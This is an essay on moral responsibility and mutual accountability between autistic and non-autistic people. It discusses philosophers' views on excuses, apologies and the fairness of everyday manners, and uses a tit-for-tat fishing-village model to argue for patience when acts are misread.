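Jefferson and Sifferd describe an autistic student absorbed in organising his study materials at a college library. He misses the announcement that the library will close in ten minutes. The librarian, who has to collect her children, looks at him more and more anxiously, then points at the clock and asks whether he is almost finished. He doesn't realise she means he must finish now. When she finally tells him to leave, he cannot just throw everything into a bag and go.

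Suppose she complains to the student the next day. He has harmed her, but he may not know it, since he has never heard of her children. She may have harmed him too. If she flashed the lights to clear the room, she probably thought of it as a neutral signal, but he may have found it painful.

She believes she has already complained several times, by looking at him, pointing and asking. As far as he knows, she said nothing was wrong and then suddenly lost her temper. If he shows distress by going silent, she may find it just as hard to detect.

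Even when one of them voices a complaint, the other has to recognise it as one. He might take "You were here very late last night" as praise for his diligence. Conversely, she may hear sarcasm when he sincerely asks exactly when the announcement goes out. He might also understand the facts but miss the demand. He could start leaving at nine, as he would adjust to a new bus timetable, without seeing that he had let anyone down.

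The student may answer that he was concentrating and didn't hear, or he may dispute the complaint because the notice on the door gives a later closing time. The librarian then has to tell an honest excuse from an evasion, and the tone of voice and eye contact she usually relies on may mislead her. Dishaw (2024) argues in *Moral Understanding Between You and Me* that justifying oneself to someone takes more than giving the correct reasons. A person who gives his reasons and walks off before the other can respond shows that he doesn't care whether she accepts them. That is often true, but the student may walk off because he thinks he has fully answered her.

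Dishaw also argues that people cannot delegate a justification the way they can delegate a tax return. The injured person is entitled to hear it from the person responsible. But Dishaw allows for an intermediary who only carries the message. This matters here because the student might explain himself much better in an email, or with help from a friend who knows how librarians talk.

If he apologises, the librarian can accept the apology without yet forgiving him. Fine (2026), in *Navigating Morality, Agency, and Emotion in Interpersonal Contexts*, treats accepting an apology as a step between rejecting it and forgiving the wrongdoer. She can let the repair begin and wait to see what he does before she gives up her resentment.

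Finally, both of them adjust. He sets an alarm, and she tells him plainly when he has twenty minutes left. If only he changed, she would have trained him. They could also adjust too far, if she decided never to complain to him again or he never went back to the library.

Early failures make later ones worse. By the time the librarian loses her temper, she believes she has seen the student ignore four requests, and she will judge his excuse accordingly.

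Plain words do not always solve the problem. In *Autism and Interpersonal Ethics*, the philosopher Kenneth Richman quotes a post by someone who befriended a girl with Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis now included in autism. According to the post, the girl texted constantly and carried on even after her friend had set boundaries and told her to stop. The friend came to resent her. The friend had certainly done more than hint, though the post gives only one side, and "stop texting me" leaves it unclear whether the girl should stop for the evening or for good.

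### Excuses and exemptions

David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) would exempt the girl from moral responsibility altogether. Richman's *Autism and Moral Responsibility* (2017) quotes Shoemaker as doubting that the commitments of people with "high-functioning autism" are moral ones. Like McGeer, Shoemaker worries that they may just be following rules they have learned, in which case they only appear to act morally. He adds that holding someone accountable involves demanding acknowledgement and a certain emotional change, and he thinks autistic people cannot undergo that change. He concludes that they are not morally responsible for what they do.

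The studies of autistic people's moral judgement and empathy are evidence against his view. The argument from motive would also exempt too many people from blame. Plenty of non-autistic people pay their fares because that is the rule, and nobody thinks this exempts them from blame if they stop paying.

Richman thinks Shoemaker mistakes a difficulty for a complete inability. He looks at executive function, the mental control that people use to switch attention, keep new information in mind and get started on a task. He distinguishes several ways of failing to respond to a moral reason. A woman may not notice that her friend is sad. She may notice but not see this as a moral reason to act, which is the psychopath's failure. She may want to help but lack the willpower, or be unable to decide how. Or she may put the wrong thing first. In one story Richman presents, a badly injured child lay bleeding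 in the car while the father looked for a shirt to wear to the hospital. If the father could not break from his usual routine, his failure was very different from that of a man who didn't care whether the child lived.

Small changes may ease some of these difficulties. Richman cites a study by Joana Carmo and colleagues in which people listed as many words of a certain kind as they could. Autistic people produced fewer at the start and then caught up, and the difference disappeared when the researchers supplied a first word. If packing up in a library works similarly, saying "put your laptop away first" might help more than telling the student again that he is late.

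Richman concludes that autism usually gives people more excuses but seldom exempts them from responsibility. These are ordinary excuses, such as missing a fact or failing to think of an option, which anyone might do when tired, stressed or lonely. Non-autistic people may need them too when they misread autistic people. Richman limits his argument to people who can engage socially, and says that the question of responsibility doesn't arise for people with profound language or intellectual difficulties. That limit needs care, because someone who cannot speak may still be able to complain or apologise in writing.

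Nathan Stout, by contrast, accepts the claim that autism impairs accountability. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible if they can recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and react to at least some of them. In a 2016 paper, Stout uses the claim about autism to argue that their theory gives the wrong answer in some cases. According to Richman, Stout proposes that the mental systems involved must also be "functionally typical".

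Typicality seems a poor test of accountability, because it would make a person's accountability depend partly on what most other people are like. Richman also warns against reviving the old association between being atypical and being bad. The test would be even less helpful for other species. A reasonable Martian might be typical of Martians but very unlike any human, and to apply the test we would already have to know which comparison mattered.

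Richman thinks everyone who can take part in moral life has a duty to do so, which has the awkward consequence that autistic people would have to work harder than others to do their duty. He considers reducing the duty, but he also thinks that excusing people too readily treats them like children. The people he consulted also gave him the impression that autistic adults want to be held accountable. Perhaps the best solution is to keep the duty, blame people less when an honest attempt fails, and expect others to do some of the work.

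Richman takes one proposal from autistic adults, an "individualized responsibility plan" modelled on the education plans that schools write for pupils with special needs. It would probably be written after a particular incident, to help the person avoid similar trouble later. Such a plan could easily become a manual for managing the person, unless they helped to write it and it also covered what other people should do.

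### Learning from an audience

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit think people's ability to respond to reasons depends partly on others who praise and blame them. Jefferson and Sifferd illustrate the view with a police officer who knows the rules about using force but has begun to act on her temper instead. If she wears a body camera for some months, she may start thinking about how she would justify each arrest to the people watching, and eventually she may not need the camera. On McGeer and Pettit's view, the audience makes her notice reasons she had stopped noticing, rather than only frightening her into behaving well.

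In later work, McGeer describes responsible agency as a skill that people develop as others hold them to reasons they do not yet fully accept. If she is right, the objective attitude can be self-fulfilling, because someone who never receives complaints gets no practice in answering them. This is a strong reason not to exempt people too quickly.

But McGeer and Pettit's view could also imply that people who miss frowns and hints are less responsible. Jefferson and Sifferd avoid this by separating two roles of feedback, informing people and motivating them. A man tempted to take his neighbour's car sees why he shouldn't when he imagines how betrayed she would feel. He is also motivated to leave it alone because he doesn't want her to condemn him and wants to be able to justify himself to her. Jefferson and Sifferd think autistic people's difficulties mostly concern the information, so others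 may need to state it outright. The autistic actor Rick Glassman tells people to say so if they find him weird, because he won't pick up on it himself. He says this makes them feel safe.

Jefferson and Sifferd argue that when two people cannot easily read each other, both have an obligation to make up for it, and that someone who spells out her expectations is treating the other as a moral agent. The example of the girl who went on texting suggests that they may be a little too optimistic about how much being explicit can achieve, but their point about respect doesn't depend on it always working.

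Wanting to justify oneself is different from wanting approval. A department head may divide the work in a way that her colleagues dislike but that she can defend as fair. Jefferson and Sifferd suggest that autistic people often care more about whether they can justify an act than about whether others approve of it. They admit that the evidence is partly anecdotal. They speculate that this is because people who cannot easily tell what an audience thinks have to rely more on their own judgement.

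This can be an advantage when the audience is bad. A man whose friends all cheat on their taxes will hear no criticism from them if he cheats too. He is better protected from joining them if he applies the rule against cheating whatever they think. However, consistency protects people only if the rule is good. If bees had a rule that they must kill their surplus brothers, a perfectly consistent bee would kill them all, while a less consistent one might spare a favourite. Jefferson and Sifferd also accept that everyone first learns rules from an audience.

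Jules Holroyd also suggests imagining an ideal audience. Jefferson and Sifferd reply that anyone who could work out what such an audience would say would hardly need its help. They advise people to seek out anyone their actions may harm, especially those whose lives are too different from their own to imagine well. The librarian could ask autistic students about the flashing lights before assuming that nobody minds them. The student could ask the librarian what happens when he stays late.

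This seems the most useful advice in the debate, and it applies equally to both sides, but it has limits. Jefferson and Sifferd note that oppressed people sometimes accept the norms that oppress them, and a drone brought up in the hive might tell the visitor that his sisters are right to kill him. A raccoon cannot say anything about how people treat it, so those who harm it can be accountable only to other people who complain on its behalf.

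### What an apology has to share

In June 2020, an interviewer asked the American football player Drew Brees about players who knelt during the national anthem to protest against racial injustice. Brees said that he would never agree with anyone disrespecting the flag, and talked about his grandfathers' service in the Second World War. He apologised within a day. The commentator Michael Wilbon believed the apology was sincere but was still angry, because Brees hadn't addressed the implication that black protesters were unpatriotic. Wilbon's father and uncles had also served, and had come home to segregated buses.

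Dishaw uses this case to argue that an apology should aim at a shared moral understanding of the wrong, and that sincerity and remorse are not enough. The wrongdoer has to understand what he did wrong, recognise the other person's good reasons for objecting, and acknowledge to her that he accepts those reasons as his own. In another of Dishaw's examples, a man loses his friend's art-school portfolio on the subway and puts off telling her for days. He apologises for losing it, but she is most upset that he didn't trust her enough to tell her immediately.

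Dishaw adds that an apology is defective if the wrongdoer is only taking someone else's word that he did wrong. This seems to be a problem for apologies between people with very different minds. The man who told his friend that she looked haggard doesn't see why it should hurt to hear something she already knew, so he has to take her word for it.

But he may understand the moral reason without understanding her psychology. A woman who likes spiders can see that she shouldn't have put one on her brother's pillow because it terrified him, even if she doesn't understand his terror. The man could likewise say, "I'm sorry I hurt you. I still don't see why hearing it was worse than knowing it, but I believe you that it was, and I won't do it again." This seems to meet all of Dishaw's requirements. An apology from Mike, Field's invented truth-teller, would fall short because he struggles to believe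 that hurt feelings matter so much.

The man may have reason to apologise even though he was trying to be kind. Strawson says that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one showed an attitude the other could properly resent, and to renounce it. The man's kind intention excuses him and leaves him no bad attitude to renounce. But Richman suggests that it can make sense to take responsibility even for something one wasn't strictly responsible for. Doing so may help the other person understand what happened, and it gives her some reason to trust him. The man's excuse also covers only the first such remark, since he now knows how she feels about them.

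Someone can therefore accept a complaint without fully understanding the person who makes it. The man has to know what his friend is objecting to, accept that she is entitled to object, and change what he does. Brees failed at the first step, since he apologised without addressing the main complaint. Shared understanding is a reasonable further aim, but two beings can hold each other to account without always reaching it.

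Dishaw partly allows for this, because he claims only that people owe each other an attempt. The injured person can also release the other from it by saying she doesn't need him to understand, as long as he doesn't do it again. But only she can do this. If he told her that he would never understand her and that they should move on, he would be excusing himself from something he owed her.

Dishaw also thinks that people can lose their claim to further discussion by unreasonably rejecting an honest attempt to reason with them, though only on that occasion and not because of their past record. People with different minds need to be especially careful in judging when this has happened. A man who asks his friend for the third time how it can hurt to hear something she already knew may seem to be rejecting her complaint when he is trying to understand it.

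## Rules of conduct that both sides can live with

A woman who has explained three times why a remark hurt her might prefer a simple rule against commenting on people's looks. Such rules save people guesswork, especially strangers, who have little time to explain themselves. But a rule meant to spare feelings has to be based on somebody's feelings, and Shope argues that ordinary manners are based on those of non-autistic people.

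He compares manners to car safety tests that use only dummies proportioned like an average man. The engineers may not have thought that women mattered less, but women are more likely to be badly hurt or killed in a crash. Non-autistic people likewise developed manners that suited themselves, mostly before anyone had a concept of autism.

### Sensitivities, hints and pretence

Manners protect some feelings but not others. Telling a friend that she looks haggard is rude because most non-autistic people would feel worse for hearing it. Saying "I'll call you" without asking first isn't rude, though Cynthia Kim dreads such calls and asking would take almost no effort. People also tend to think that anyone should have foreseen the friend's hurt, but that Kim's dread is a personal quirk. At Autscape, an annual conference for autistic people, participants wear coloured badges to show whether they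 want company. One colour means that the wearer doesn't want to be approached, and another means that the wearer would like to talk but finds it hard to start.

Manners also rely on hints. Shope imagines two flatmates, Lu and Dalilah. Dalilah, who is autistic, loves board games, and Lu plays them out of kindness although they bore her. When Dalilah asks whether she enjoyed one, Lu says something nice about the pieces and expects Dalilah to notice that she hasn't answered. But Dalilah asked because she wanted to know, so she misses the hint and keeps suggesting games. After a stressful week Lu blurts out the truth, and Dalilah wonders how far she can trust her. Lu has sat through some dull evenings because of the misunderstanding, but most people would think Dalilah was the one overreacting. To prevent the misunderstanding, Dalilah would have had to guess that Lu would mistake her question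 for a request for reassurance.

Body language can also be a hint. In another of his examples, John, who has just started work at a grocery store, has trouble cleaning up a mess. While his manager Roberta goes over the procedure with him, he stares at his zip and fiddles with it. Roberta decides that he is another disrespectful teenager, but he is listening as well as he can. Eye contact is painful and distracting for him, and fiddling helps him cope with the fluorescent light, so trying to look attentive would make it harder for him to listen.

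Polite pretence can mislead people. Kay asks his friend Minali what she thinks of his new haircut. She thinks it looks a little goofy but tells him it looks great. If Kay is not autistic, he probably wanted a compliment and won't rely much on her answer. If he is autistic, he is more likely to have wanted her opinion, and he will now be too confident in the haircut and in Minali's judgement. Tactful silence can also mislead people. An actor who trips on stage knows he fell, so his wife is being kind if she never mentions it. Someone who doesn't know he has made a mistake learns nothing from such silence and will probably repeat it.

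These examples describe tendencies, as Shope stresses. Some autistic people would surely rather not hear that their haircut looks goofy.

### Whether manners are unfair

Several philosophers have defended manners as morally important. Karen Stohr argues that they give people a way to express moral attitudes. For example, a woman who keeps her place in a queue shows that she regards the others as her equals. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that people who always took account of each other's aims could still fail to respect one another if they never showed it. Laws against murder burden murderers, and few people consider that an objection to those laws. If manners do so much good, perhaps some harm to a small minority is acceptable too.

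Shope replies that manners fail autistic people by these philosophers' own standards. John respects Roberta but cannot show it in a way she will recognise. One of Buss's examples of disrespect is a listener who stares into the middle distance, which is very close to what John does when he is trying hard to listen. Stohr also accepts that a convention can be mistaken. She holds that denying black Americans titles such as "Mrs", a custom Martin Luther King Jr. condemned, was rude even though the etiquette of the time allowed it. By the same reasoning, a convention is bad if it makes a respectful listener seem insolent.

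This reply seems right about eye contact but less decisive about tact. White lies like those that mislead Kay may spare other people real pain, and a rule isn't unfair just because it suits most of the people who live under it. The complaint is strongest when the majority could easily change a rule and doesn't bother.

### Shope's remedies

The most direct remedy is to change the conventions. The Dutch are famously blunt, so a society can evidently manage with less pretence. But Shope thinks that abolishing it elsewhere would do a lot of cultural harm, and that blunt speech would be hard on people with social anxiety and some people with ADHD. He favours smaller changes. Eye contact could become optional with little loss, since people who like it could still look at each other and there are many other ways to show respect. People could also stop expecting a cheerful answer to "How are you?"

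John could also tell Roberta that he is autistic and explain about eye contact. Disclosure can improve rapport, as the larger of the two storytelling experiments suggested. But Roberta might think he was making excuses, or believe him and then treat him as a stereotype. He would have to repeat the explanation to every new colleague, and he could hardly do it with every customer. Many autistic people can't disclose that they are autistic because they don't know it.

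Education would make disclosure safer, and some evidence suggests that people who know more about autism form better first impressions of those who disclose it. But Shope doubts that most people would remember the details, because they would rarely use them and schools would have to teach about many other conditions. Even people who know the facts can find it hard to act on them. Kim's husband took decades to learn to communicate with her directly.

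Shope therefore puts most of his hope in five virtues, which he would like children to learn as part of being polite. The first is humility about one's ability to read other people. Following the philosopher Shannon Spaulding, he says people usually use shortcuts to work out what others are thinking. They assume that someone who seems similar to them means what they would mean, and they judge someone who seems different by a stereotype. Roberta does both. She assumes John's lack of eye contact means what it would mean if she did it, and she has firm views about teenagers. People can also mistake a custom for a fact about human nature. In some cultures people arrive late without meaning any disrespect, but where lateness is an insult, it may seem obvious that a late guest thinks her time matters more than her host's.

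Attentiveness means noticing more than the conventional signals. Bev, an autistic woman, saw that Sally, a normally neat colleague, had dirt on her shoe and an untucked shirt, and she asked the others what was wrong. They had been watching Sally's face and noticed nothing. Sally had just come from the hospital, where her mother was very ill.

Patience, as Shope understands it, includes waiting for more evidence before judging someone's character. If Roberta waits, she may see John clean up the next spill exactly as she told him to. Consideration means adjusting to other people's needs, including those that no convention covers. The fifth virtue is trust, because consideration does little good if people don't believe someone who tells them what he needs. A boss may suspect that an employee who asks to wear headphones wants to slack off. He could ask himself how much he would lose by agreeing,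 since they can talk again if the work suffers.

None of these virtues works well alone. A trusting boss who never considers his staff's needs won't help them much, and patience is out of place in an emergency. People who meet only briefly, like a cashier and a customer, have little chance to show anything except humility, though that may be all they need.

### Translation

In *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), Jim Sinclair, whose attempt to comfort a sobbing man Kennett used as an example, described the work of understanding people with different minds. The essay was mainly for parents who were grieving over having an autistic child and often felt they couldn't get through to the child. Sinclair replies that they have been relying on signals and meanings the child doesn't share, like someone who starts an intimate conversation with a person who doesn't know their language, then concludes that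 that person can't relate to anyone. Sinclair says the parents need to give up the assumption of shared meanings, start from something more basic, translate, and check that the child has understood.

Suppose a small girl leaves the room whenever her father sings to her. He feels rejected, because her brother would mean it as a rejection. If he stops assuming that she means the same thing, he may notice that she always stops just outside the door. Perhaps she likes the song but finds it too loud. He can check by singing more quietly and seeing whether she stays.

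Sinclair admits that relating to an autistic child takes more work than relating to a non-autistic one, but points out that autistic people do the same work whenever they deal with everybody else. "We spend our entire lives doing this," Sinclair writes, and then other people tell them they can't relate. In an earlier piece that Shope quotes, Sinclair reports never having met anyone else who took as much care over such differences. This is one person's testimony, and it is better evidence of Sinclair's own efforts than of how little other people try. Parents also owe their child more effort than colleagues owe each other. But Sinclair explains very well why someone might be tired of being told to try harder to fit in.

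*The Critic as Neurocosmopolite* (Savarese and Zunshine, 2014) discusses what the majority might do in return. Ralph Savarese, a literary scholar with an autistic son, coined the word "neurocosmopolitanism" for the feeling of being respectfully at home with all kinds of minds. He first used it in an essay on Tito Mukhopadhyay, a writer whom doctors would call severely autistic. Mukhopadhyay recognises one man's voice by a smell of squashed tomato, and he had to learn how other people think before he could describe this to them. Savarese wanted non-autistic people to make an equal effort, partly by learning to see their own habits as strange. Lisa Zunshine suggests that if someone walks off in the middle of a conversation, you should assume that you are the one who can't read minds, and then either try harder to understand or admit that you can't tell what the other person meant.

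The writer Nick Walker, quoted in Stimpunks' *Neurocosmopolitanism*, uses "neurocosmopolitanism" for a society that treats no kind of mind as normal or the default. It's an attractive ideal, but carers and schools need funding as well as goodwill. *The Myth of Neurocosmopolitanism* discusses autistic writers from the Global South and a community of intellectually disabled adults in West Bengal, and draws attention to the lack of support and resources there.

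Translation also has to suit the individual. Savarese's son DJ asks people to ignore his involuntary gestures, including his signs for "done" and "break", and to wait in silence until he can reply. If they treat the gestures as meaningful, he becomes more stressed and finds it harder to answer. But someone else who signs "done" may well mean it, so a listener who applied DJ's advice to all autistic people could ignore a refusal.

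### Patience when acts are misread

The two fishing villages can show why patience matters when any two parties answer like with like and may misread each other. The example is not a finding about autism. The payoffs are still 5 for a one-sided attack, 0 for suffering one, 3 for peace and 1 for a feud. Each village now starts by forbearing and then copies whatever it thinks the other did last season. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

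One year the eastern village mistakes a net torn by a storm for an attack. The next season it cuts the western village's nets, while the western village, which has noticed nothing wrong, does not attack. The season after that, the western village retaliates, but the eastern village has gone back to peace because it was not attacked the season before. From then on they take turns attacking, each believing that it is only retaliating. Each gets 5 one season and 0 the next, an average of 2.5.

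Only another misreading can break this pattern. If the villages mistake attacks for forbearance as often as the reverse, the next misreading is equally likely to restore peace or to start a feud in which both attack every season. One further misreading, in peace or in a feud, sets them taking turns again. In the long run they spend a quarter of their seasons at peace, half taking turns and a quarter in a feud, so each village averages

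¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two villages that never misread each other would score 3 each. If they sometimes mistake accidents for attacks and attacks for accidents, they average 2.25 however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes prolong both peace and quarrels. If they only ever mistake accidents for attacks, they end up in a permanent feud and score 1 each.

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that a more forgiving strategy, generous tit for tat, did better when players sometimes make mistakes. It answers restraint with restraint but lets some apparent attacks pass. Frozen Evolution gives the rate of forgiveness as 30 per cent. With the villages' payoffs, the rate is one in three, the most a village can forgive without making it profitable for the other to attack.

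To see why, suppose a village forgives an attack with probability *q*, and its neighbour is thinking of attacking once and then going back to peace. The attack would gain the neighbour 5 − 3 = 2 this season. Next season the village retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the neighbour then gets 0 instead of 3. If the neighbour cares about next season as much as this one, the attack brings no net gain as long as

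3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, or *q* ≤ 1/3.

The neighbour could also attack every season. It would then get 5 whenever the village forgave it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is better than peace only if *q* is more than a half, so the temptation to attack once sets the limit on *q*.

In the table, each village misreads the other one season in a hundred. The last two columns ignore misreadings.

| How often a village forgives | Average payoff for two such villages | Neighbour's net gain from a single attack | Neighbour's average if it always attacks |
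|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.25 | −1 | 1 |
| One time in three | 2.98 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Half the time | 2.99 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Always | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Forgiving one attack in three brings nearly all the benefits of forgiveness, and forgiving more often invites exploitation. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes how this could happen in a whole population. Unconditional cooperators can gradually replace strict reciprocators by chance, and once there are enough of them, players who always defect can move in. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that forgiveness also helps cooperation survive mistakes and exploiters when players take turns to move. But Discover's *Forgiveness Math* quotes Sigmund as warning that generous cooperation is not the usual outcome. The generous players also needed help from less generous players, who later disappeared.

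The villages' mistakes are random, whereas people often misread the same behavior the same way every time. John never meets Roberta's eyes, so if she overlooked it one time in three, she would still resent him the other two. She would do much better to ask him once what it means. Forgiving at random mainly helps players who can't ask each other what they meant.

Unlimited patience is dangerous for people too. Shope acknowledges that many women grow up learning to be trusting and considerate, that some men exploit this, and that women may need to be distrustful to protect themselves. If a colleague keeps standing too close to a woman, she can move away before she knows what he means by it, without blaming him yet. If he does it again after she has plainly told him to stop, she has good reason to complain. Autistic people face a similar danger, since those who take others at their word are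 easier to deceive and abuse.

Not everyone receives the same patience, either. American schools punish black children more often than white ones, and teachers can mistake autistic behaviour for defiance. A black autistic child may therefore need the most patience from teachers but get the least.

### Who should adapt

If a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them autistic, and everyone has one conversation with everyone else, 19,600 of the conversations will be between an autistic person and a non-autistic person. If the autistic people do all the adapting in these conversations, each of them has to adapt 980 times, whereas if the non-autistic people do it all, each has to adapt only 20 times. Someone adapts in all 19,600 conversations either way, but each autistic person would have to do it 49 times as often as each non-autistic person would.

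This is a good reason for the majority to do some of the adapting, but not all of it. Nearly a thousand people would have to learn skills they seldom used, while each autistic person can learn a common code and use it every day. It is probably best for the majority to make the changes that require little knowledge of autism, such as giving plain instructions, asking before they phone and not judging people by their eye contact. It is reasonable to expect autistic people to learn the rules that prevent real hurt, such as the one about friends' looks. Friends and colleagues can work out the rest between them.

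The difficulty of each adjustment matters as well as the number of adjustments. Roberta loses almost nothing by ignoring where John looks, but looking at her causes him pain and makes him miss some of what she says.

Some adjustments affect how a person treats others, and some only conceal what he is like. A man who stops commenting on his friend's looks is treating her better. If he stops flapping his hands only because strangers find it odd, he is hiding something harmless. Shope cites research that links masking to exhaustion, anxiety and depression, and reports that it is one of the main correlates of suicidality in autistic adults. These are correlations, and distress may also lead people to mask more, but masking still looks far too risky to demand as a courtesy. If others would only have to get used to a trait, they have little right to ask a person to hide it.

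In the introduction to *Ethics and Neurodiversity* (Herrera and Perry, 2013), Herrera asks whether society may force someone who honestly doesn't find something offensive to act as if he did. It seems fair to require him to stop doing what offends people if it really hurts them, but unfair to require him to pretend to share their feelings.

Non-autistic people can have the same complaint. If Lu had to announce everything she disliked, she might feel she was giving up a kind of tact she values. She and Dalilah could agree that a direct question will get an honest answer, and that Dalilah will ask only when she wants one. Lu could then keep her other opinions to herself, and neither would have to pretend.

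### When needs conflict

Suppose two people share an office. One finds noise painful, and the other has to hum to avoid being overwhelmed. Both may be autistic, so it doesn't help to ask which of them belongs to the majority, or to tell them to respect each other's differences. Herrera doubts that people can honour every claim based on difference, and thinks any useful account of justice will require hard choices.

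The choice may be easier if their employer can pay for a second room. That would give both of them what they need, so the employer may owe them more than either owes the other. They could also work different hours, or she could wear headphones if she can bear them.

If none of this is possible, they should compare what each would lose. If the humming makes it impossible for her to work, and silence only makes him a little uneasy, he should give way. Each of them feels only one side of the problem, so they might try each arrangement for a week and tell each other honestly how it went. Having had the office first is a weak argument for keeping things as they were, and non-autistic people could use the same argument to defend every existing rule of manners.

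Suppose he wants to hum and she wants quiet. If they would lose about the same by giving way, they can take turns, with quiet in the mornings and humming in the afternoons. If he hums one morning, she can object, but she should first ask whether he has noticed. If she complains in the afternoon, he can tell her that it is his turn. If he turns out to need to hum every morning, they should make a different agreement.
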